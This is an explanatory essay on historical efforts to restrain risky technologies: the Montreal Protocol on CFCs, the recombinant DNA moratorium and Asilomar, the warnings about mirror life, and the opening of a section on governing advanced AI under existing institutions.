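Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison people. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam, and as solvents. CFCs looked like a white ball from Bostrom's urn, meaning a beneficial technology, but turned out to be close to his Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people each have a reason to do a little damage.

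In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases went. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing destroys them in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

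Business as usual at that point meant fast growth. Output of the two main CFCs had risen by more than 10% a year since 1960, to about 800,000 tonnes. After Molina and Rowland's warning, many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned most of these cans. The main producers' output fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. Then other uses grew, and by 1987 output was back at its 1974 level.

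In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Ice clouds form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine from CFCs into forms that destroy ozone quickly once the sun returns. Researchers confirmed this explanation only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, so the negotiators knew about the ozone loss but had no proof that CFCs were responsible.

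### How the treaty works

The 1987 text required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. It also froze halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. The treaty defines a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

and weights each gas by the ozone it destroys per tonne compared with CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs. CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8, so a country could keep using ten tonnes of it by giving up eight tonnes of CFC-11. Each country could thus start with whichever uses were cheapest to replace.

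Halving consumption would not have been enough, because chlorine would have gone on building up in the stratosphere. Governments therefore tightened the rules repeatedly.

| Year | Main decision |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFC use and freeze halons |
| 1990 | End CFC and halon use by 2000, add two more solvents, set up a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992 | Bring the CFC deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996, add the pesticide methyl bromide and the CFC substitutes called HCFCs |
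| 1997 | Require licences for imports and exports |
| 2007 | Bring forward the end of HCFCs |
| 2016 | Cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later group of substitutes |

The parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority vote that binds them all, although in practice they have relied on consensus. Gromyko refused to accept this kind of majority rule for punishments in 1946. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

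At least every four years, expert panels assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of ultraviolet radiation and the available substitutes. The panel on substitutes includes many engineers from industry, who can tell governments whether a factory could do without a chemical. The treaty partly escapes the dilemma David Collingridge described, because its first cuts were modest and its members could tighten them as they learned more.

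Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person each year got ten more years to comply. Since 1991 a Multilateral Fund has paid the extra cost of converting their factories. An executive committee runs the fund, and several UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over.

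Members also had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later some products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The ban exempted non-members that could show they were meeting the limits.

### Why staying out did not pay

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett uses game theory to explain why the trade measures mattered. In an invented example with ten identical countries, giving up CFCs costs a country 5 units and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit. If all ten give them up, each gains 10 − 5 = 5. But a country that stays out while the other nine act gains 9, so each has a reason to stay out, and nobody acts.

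Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that each broken trading relationship costs each side 1 unit. If *k* other countries have joined, a country that joins gets (*k* + 1) − 5 − (9 − *k*). One that stays out gets *k* − *k* = 0, because lost trade cancels the benefit of the members' efforts.

| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade measures | Stay out, no trade measures | Join, trade measures | Stay out, trade measures |
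|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Without trade measures, a country always does better by staying out of the treaty, but with them it does better by joining once seven others have joined. From then on, every country wants to join. Reaching seven is difficult because the first countries to join do worst. A minimum-participation rule solves this by delaying the treaty and its trade ban until eight countries have ratified, so early members risk nothing. The Montreal Protocol had such a rule, which required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances.

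Barrett also asks whether members would carry out the threat of a trade ban, which would cost them sales. He thinks they would, because without one, CFC factories could move to countries outside the treaty and undo the members' cuts.

Real countries differed. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the United States $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans at about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone, mostly from skin-cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. Even if the agency overestimated the benefits tenfold, acting alone was worthwhile. The United States therefore needed no threat to cut its own use, though countries with less to gain might have needed one.

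It is hard to tell how much the threat of trade measures achieved, because the measures would not be used if the threat worked. South Korea exported products containing CFCs and joined in 1992, which fits Barrett's account. China and India stayed out in 1987 and joined only after governments had agreed on the fund, so trade measures alone were probably not enough to persuade them.

### The world without the treaty

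Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published the best-known simulation of a world without the Montreal Protocol in 2009. They let ozone-depleting gases grow by 3% a year in a model that links the chemistry of the atmosphere to its winds and temperatures. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Severe depletion at the poles lasted all year. In the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

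*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, published by Paul Young and colleagues in 2021, estimates how ozone loss without the treaty would have affected plants and the climate. Stronger ultraviolet radiation stunts plants, which then take up less carbon dioxide. In the simulation without the treaty, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, and the extra carbon dioxide in the air added 0.5 to 1°C of warming. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and their direct effect brought the total additional warming to about 2.5°C. The estimate for plants is less certain than the one for CFCs, because few experiments have exposed plants to anything like that much ultraviolet radiation.

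Both results depend on CFC use continuing to grow for decades. At 3% a year, output in 2065 would be ten times that of 1987, whereas at 1% it would only be about double. The historical record does not show which rate is right, because output of the two main CFCs grew by about 6% a year from 1982 to 1987 but had no net growth from 1974 to 1987.

It also seems very unlikely that governments would have let two thirds of the ozone layer disappear without acting. Some had restricted spray cans before anyone had observed any damage, and by the American government's own figures, acting alone was worthwhile. The simulations therefore compare the treaty with a world of frozen policy and growing demand, not with one in which governments reacted as usual. Using them to measure the treaty's achievement is like using RCP8.5 as the baseline for measuring the effect of climate policy.

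A world that acted only after seeing harm would still have done considerably worse than the real one. CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average, so about 61% of it remains 50 years after emissions stop. A government that waited for skin-cancer statistics would have acted even later, since the disease can take decades to develop. Separate national bans would also have left factories free to move to countries without them. The treaty probably helped mainly by making the phase-out faster and nearly universal. This may have prevented several decades of damage, though the ozone layer probably would not have been lost entirely without it.

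Comparisons over shorter periods are more reliable because governments would have had less time to change course. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that continued growth in ozone-depleting gases would have made the Antarctic hole about 40% larger by 2013. In NOAA (2026), a release from the American ocean and atmosphere agency, Newman avoids any assumption about growth by using the gases' peak level in 2000. He estimates that if the gases were still at that level, the 2026 hole, which averaged 25 million square kilometres that season, would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

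### The CFC-11 mystery

By 2010 even developing countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Scientists can calculate total emissions without visiting a factory, because

emissions = change in the atmospheric total + natural loss

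Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and natural processes destroy 2% of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes, emissions must have added 70,000. Old refrigerators and foam still leak CFC-11, but Montzka and colleagues found that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year even though reported production was close to zero. Leaks from old equipment could not easily explain the increase.

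The global figure gave little indication of where the emissions came from. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan and traced the wind backwards from each spike in CFC-11. In 2019 they attributed 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

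The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their level of a decade earlier, and Axios' *UN report* (2023) describes a significant decline since 2018. The treaty has no penalty comparable to the automatic punishments Baruch wanted. Public evidence was enough in this case, probably because the Chinese government had little interest in protecting small foam makers who were breaking its laws.

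Monitoring also has gaps, and no station was close enough to locate the rest of the rise in CFC-11. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on terms for the host countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade, and observed emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacture, still exceed what countries report. HFC-23 does not harm ozone but is one of the most powerful greenhouse gases the treaty covers.

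Some emissions that damage the ozone layer are legal. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other products) because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues challenge both assumptions in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). According to Down To Earth's report on the study, *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes. Together, these figures imply that emissions are about 19 times what a 0.5% leak would have produced in 2000. The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

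### When the ozone layer will recover

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that these dates assume current policies remain in place. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

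Reimann and colleagues estimate that feedstock emissions at current rates would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. This implies recovery in about 2066 without the extra emissions, much later than the assessment's 2040 for the world outside the polar regions. The two probably define recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year reveals little about the trend. The 2025 Antarctic hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. To distinguish recovery from such year-to-year variation, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked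 for the pattern of recovery, by month and altitude, that falling chlorine should produce. They found this pattern in satellite data, which is much better evidence of recovery than a run of small holes.

### Why it worked

People who doubt that the Montreal Protocol is a model for other problems usually point to five favourable conditions. Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone had about a quarter of the market. Substitutes were available, scientists could measure the gases in the air, the cost was modest, and the damage was reversible. Barrett emphasises the low cost relative to the benefits, which gave rich countries a reason to act even without a treaty.

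Edward Parson, a historian of the treaty, disputes the claim about substitutes in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). Good replacements for many uses did not exist in 1987. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed its search when regulation threatened again. On Parson's account, the deadlines and the expert panels helped produce the substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments acted on a theory, before they had proof of harm. Both men are persuasive about how things looked in 1987, but chemists did find substitutes at a tolerable price, which no treaty could have guaranteed.

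Some of those substitutes, the HFCs, do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to cut them until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The 2022 assessment estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, as Braun (2023) reports in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*. As of July 2026, 25 parties had not ratified the amendment, and its ban on HFC trade with countries outside it does not start until 2033.

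Petteri Taalas, then head of the WMO, rejected the view that ozone was a special case and, as quoted by Braun, called it a precedent for moving away from fossil fuels. The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for treaty design, since other agreements can copy its expert panels, fund and trade measures, but a weaker one for the economics. Replacing the coolant in a refrigerator is a much smaller job than replacing the power station that runs it, and when joining costs more, trade measures must impose larger losses on countries that stay out before they work. In the ten-country example, if giving up the product costs 15 units instead of 5, staying out is the better choice even when all nine others have joined.

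## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: limits set by scientists

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol knew that ozone was disappearing, though they had no proof that CFCs were to blame. In 1974, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had been harmed. In 2024, another group asked the world not to create mirror organisms, which nobody yet knows how to make.

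Researchers make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut and join DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies it whenever the cell divides, and may make the protein the added gene encodes, such as human insulin.

### A voluntary moratorium

In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed a practical way to recombine DNA. Two years earlier the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. One fear, as Russo recounts in *Another Asilomar?*, was that altered bacteria might transmit cancer.

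The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to look into the hazards, and he gathered a small group in April 1974. The group's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, appeared in *Science* that July. Its 11 signatories, who included Boyer and Cohen, asked researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment until the dangers had been evaluated. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

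Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science. The nearest precedent was a weaker request in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that Germany could use. They did not ask anyone to stop experimenting, and a French team published anyway.

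### Matching precautions to risk

About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment, but they wanted to defer a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

The precautions were of two kinds. Physical containment meant safety cabinets, filtered air and sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using bacteria that researchers had weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. The two multiply:

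expected survivors = bacteria that escape × share that can survive outside

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, later required that no more than one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. If an accident released a million of them, the expected number that could do so would be at most 0.01.

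The guidelines the NIH issued in June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They were based on the assumption that DNA from humans' close relatives was the most likely to carry a virus that could infect people. The table is a simplified version of the rules for taking unsorted DNA from a source and putting it into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|
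| Bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | Ordinary | Standard laboratory strain |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | Restricted access, safety cabinets | Weakened strain |
| Mammals other than primates | Controlled entry, air flowing inwards | Weakened strain |
| Primates, including humans | Sealed, with airlocks | Weakened strain |

Researchers could also work with primate DNA in the third type of laboratory if tests in animals had confirmed the weakness of the strain.

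### How the rules were relaxed

Evidence soon accumulated that the guidelines were too strict. Specialists in infectious disease who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not realistically become an epidemic microbe because it had lost too many of the traits it would need. The same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium that picks up such a gene usually cannot make a working protein from it. The NIH also tested the original fear directly, in an experiment where researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

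The NIH loosened the guidelines in December 1978, and in January 1980 it moved most experiments with the standard strain to the lowest level of containment. It could do this quickly because the rules were conditions on grants rather than a statute, which would have been harder to revise. Members of Congress had proposed several bills on recombinant DNA, but none passed. The case fits David Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that are easy to reverse.

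James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. Ordinary recombinant DNA research has not caused an epidemic. The first few years prove little, because laboratories were taking strict precautions, but the decades of work under looser rules are good evidence that the fear was exaggerated. Biologists could not have known this in 1974, and the moratorium delayed most of the affected experiments by only about seven months.

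The guidelines probably hindered research more than the moratorium did. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because it had no suitable sealed laboratory at home. The experiment failed because of contamination. That year, a rival group working with Genentech, a new company, made human insulin in bacteria using a chemically built gene, a method the guidelines hardly restricted. American regulators approved the product in 1982, so patients probably did not wait much longer than they would have without the rules.

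### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This is defensible for a four-day meeting, because biologists were well placed to judge whether a bacterium might escape but had no special authority on the other questions. Omitting commerce is harder to excuse, because the organisers expected significant practical uses, as they wrote in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975). Stanford had applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although they generally said they would comply.

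The guest list was also narrow. It included some lawyers and journalists but few specialists in ecology or public health, and nobody represented the technicians and cleaners who would have been among the first to fall ill. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, complained about this in an open letter to the meeting.

A dispute in 1976 suggests that wider participation would not have undermined the agreement. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, heard evidence. The board approved the research with a few extra safeguards.

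### Why researchers obeyed

Breaking the rules made sense for a laboratory only if

gain from going ahead > chance of discovery × loss if discovered

Most American academic biologists depended on NIH funding, so losing it could end a career. Violations were also likely to be discovered, because scientists get credit for an experiment only by publishing it. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in California, gave two patients genetically altered cells without the necessary approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. AI companies that pause voluntarily have no comparable funder that could punish them for breaking the pause.

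But this kind of enforcement comes only after someone has ignored a limit. At an international meeting in 2015, scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to make babies with edited genes. He Jiankui, a researcher in China, did so in secret and in 2018 announced the birth of twins. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, which may deter others.

### The secret Soviet programme

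The Soviet Union had even less to fear from the NIH. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons and came into force a month after Asilomar. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held the veto it had refused to give up in 1946.

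Soviet leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons programme at about the time they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1974 they set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Although several Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, some of the programme's staff used genetic engineering to make diseases harder to treat, which was close to what Berg's group had asked researchers not to do.

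In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The comparison limits what we can conclude from Asilomar. A voluntary rule suited academic biologists, who wanted safe laboratories and public credit, but not the leaders of the Soviet programme, who wanted dangerous microbes and secrecy. Inspection might have helped, but the American consultants' 1946 objection about atomic plants is stronger in biology, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons and is much smaller than a uranium plant. Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected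 the draft.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. All known life makes its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would be made entirely of such molecules, and none exists.

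Early enthusiasts thought mirror life would be safe because it would hardly interact with other life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that it could serve as a sandbox for experiments. Others thought the same trait made it dangerous. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life.

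Nobody analysed the danger thoroughly until 2024. That December, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the 38 signatories had hoped to make mirror life themselves. The signatories included Church and, according to Think Global Health, two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

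Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. Adamala and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium might escape much of this detection. It could then infect an unusually wide range of plants and animals, including people, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species, and they think drugs and resistant crops could protect only some people and places. They also reject the biological containment that worked for recombinant DNA, because a weakened strain might escape its limits and other people could repeat the work without those limits.

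The hazard remains uncertain because nobody has observed such an organism. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients. The news site KZ24 reports that British government advisers have noted that its reversed molecules might help it avoid the immune system but might also make infection harder. The signatories are more credible because most were sceptical at first and some were arguing against their own research plans.

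The scientists judged the ability to create mirror life to be at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

### What has happened since

Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, a paper on ways to detect mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee also raised the risks in a report that year. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2025) is the agenda of an American workshop on the state of the science and its possible uses, not an official position. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends international guardrails well before anyone can create a mirror organism.

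Scientists discussed the problem at Asilomar again in 2025, then in Paris and Manchester, and in Singapore in September 2026. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the signatories do not believe anyone is now actively trying to create them, and that several American funders have ruled out paying for such work.

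The American government has gone furthest. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bans federal funding for research that makes microbes more dangerous, and a footnote extends the ban to the creation of mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. As in 1976, the rules do not ban privately funded work; banning it would require legislation. No government had passed a law against creating mirror life by September 2026, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu.

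### Researchers who object

Few researchers publicly defend making mirror bacteria soon, and the disagreement is mostly about how early restrictions should begin. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes large mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of an organism that is still a long way off should not stop useful molecular research. The signatories want no new limits on most such work, but they would restrict a few components that would bring someone close to making a whole organism. Starting restrictions earlier gives more protection but also blocks more useful research.

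Other objections concern the framing. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticises the discussion for concentrating on the dangers. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), two American universities hosted a meeting where more than 125 people discussed how to govern such work as it develops, setting aside whether anyone should ever do it.

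In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, founding members of the main American advisory board on biosecurity propose case-by-case questions instead. The first is whether an experiment addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat. On present evidence, mirror bacteria fail that test because chemists can make the useful molecules without them. The case-by-case approach and the ban therefore lead to the same decision for now, but they could lead to different ones if somebody found a use that only mirror bacteria could serve.

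### A pause compared with a renunciation

Berg's group asked for time to learn. Most of the work resumed within a year, and the remaining rules were settled within two. The proposal on mirror life has no end date. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, calls it a moratorium, but it would last until someone produced strong evidence of safety, which may be impossible to get. In the 1970s researchers could feed altered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory and accept the small risk. The equivalent test of a mirror bacterium would require making one. Experiments with mirror molecules and immune cells can answer part of the question, but according to notes from a British government meeting in January 2025, people will not understand many of the risks unless mirror life exists.

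This would be a poor reason to give up a technology with large benefits, but the known benefits of mirror bacteria are small and the possible loss is enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has one chance in 1,000 of causing a release that kills a billion people. The expected toll is a million deaths, so the project would have to save more than a million lives that no safer method could save. A ban is also easier to reverse, since governments can lift it if the evidence changes, whereas nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that had spread.

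Almost no research has been lost so far to the limits on mirror life, although that could change if regulators drew the line too early or too vaguely. American policy shows how, because its ban on mirror organisms is a small part of much broader rules on dangerous microbes. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that those rules could prove too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu.

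The small benefits also explain why the proposal has few opponents with money at stake. Slides from the National Academies workshop attribute interest in making mirror bacteria mainly to the technical challenge. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, an aggregator's summary and therefore weak evidence, mentions two related American grants from 2019 worth nearly $4 million in total. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, had a patent application within four months of Berg's letter. In the ozone negotiations DuPont had factories to protect, but no company sells anything that a mirror bacterium makes. Drug companies have an interest in mirror molecules, but the signatories avoided a fight with them by leaving that research alone. If the signatories had waited until a company depended on mirror bacteria, the same proposal would have threatened that company's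 investors and employees.

Even without commercial opposition to limits, governments and determined individuals remain a danger. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a plan by the research organisation RAND, lists people who dismiss the danger, people who think they can control it and people who want a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids developing such a weapon, as it forbade Biopreparat's programme. RAND recommends that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers, because secrecy would make each suspect the others of trying to create mirror life.

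Every laboratory capable of making mirror life also has to refrain, and the number of such laboratories will grow as the technology improves. If each has a 1% chance of going ahead in a given decade, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five laboratories and about 40% with 50. A scientist who broke Berg's moratorium would probably have harmed nobody, but the first violation with mirror life might cause the harm that restraint was meant to prevent, and withdrawing a grant afterwards would be too late.

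## Advanced AI under existing institutions

Advanced AI already had hundreds of millions of users when governments began to argue about restraining it, whereas the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria had no industry to fight, because nobody made or sold the bacteria. Business as usual for AI means that markets, courts and existing regulators handle it much as they have handled other technologies. On one account this would work tolerably well, because society absorbs technology slowly enough to correct its mistakes. On another, the same process would gradually leave people with little influence over the institutions that govern them, even if no AI ever seized power.

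### Why AI might spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to have profound effects, but call it "normal" because they reject the idea that AI is like a separate species to which the usual lessons about technology do not apply.

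Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Diffusion can require firms to reorganise, professions to change their habits and parliaments to pass laws.

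Faster invention therefore may not speed up the whole process much. Suppose a capability takes two years to invent and three to turn into a useful product. Workers take five more years to learn to use it, and firms and laws then take another 20 to adapt. If AI did the inventing overnight, the whole process would take 28 years instead of 30. The argument is weaker if an AI system can also build the product and fit into an office's routines as a new employee would, because the process would then take 20 years.

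History suggests that the final stage will be long. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title, Narayanan expects AI's effects to take decades too.

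Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and professional caution will slow its adoption there. Their example is a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

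If AI causes its harm when people use it, most safeguards should apply at that stage. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit what an AI system can access, monitor what it does and stop it when it misbehaves. They think people can control AI this way without first giving it the right values. In a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in their newsletter of the same name, they describe such control as not even particularly hard.

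Their general policy is resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands. The Baruch Plan attempted something similar with uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* later replied to readers who accepted the essay's economics but not its views on safety. It calls nonproliferation brittle because that policy relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

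In an invented example, a chokepoint with a 90% chance of holding each year has only a 35% chance of holding for ten years, while four independent defences that each stop 70% of attacks together let through fewer than 1%. About eight of every 1,000 attacks would still succeed. A bank can survive eight frauds, but the same defences would be inadequate if each successful attack could release a pathogen that kills a billion people. Resilience is therefore a poor answer to what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a handful of people can cause a catastrophe, and the choice of policy depends largely on whether AI will create one.

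Narayanan and Kapoor warn in the same reply that governments that neglect resilience may later have to adopt more burdensome and less effective measures. So they do not recommend pure business as usual. The defences they want are largely public goods, which markets undersupply.

They are more reluctant to legislate against distant dangers. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, they think it is premature to pass laws against the catastrophic harms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, because such laws would probably aim at the wrong targets. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. However, governments in Britain were decades late in building sewers, even though everyone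 understood their purpose.

### The argument about speed

The best-known opposing forecast is AI 2027, in which AI systems soon take over AI research. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks almost everything depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, and he was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned it.

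In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI. A better-designed system would still need permission to treat patients, for instance. They also thought researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. This concession is important because a system that could do AI research unaided could probably also do much of the work of turning inventions into products.

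The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which is making a tool available, from diffusion, which is people using it for something that matters. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

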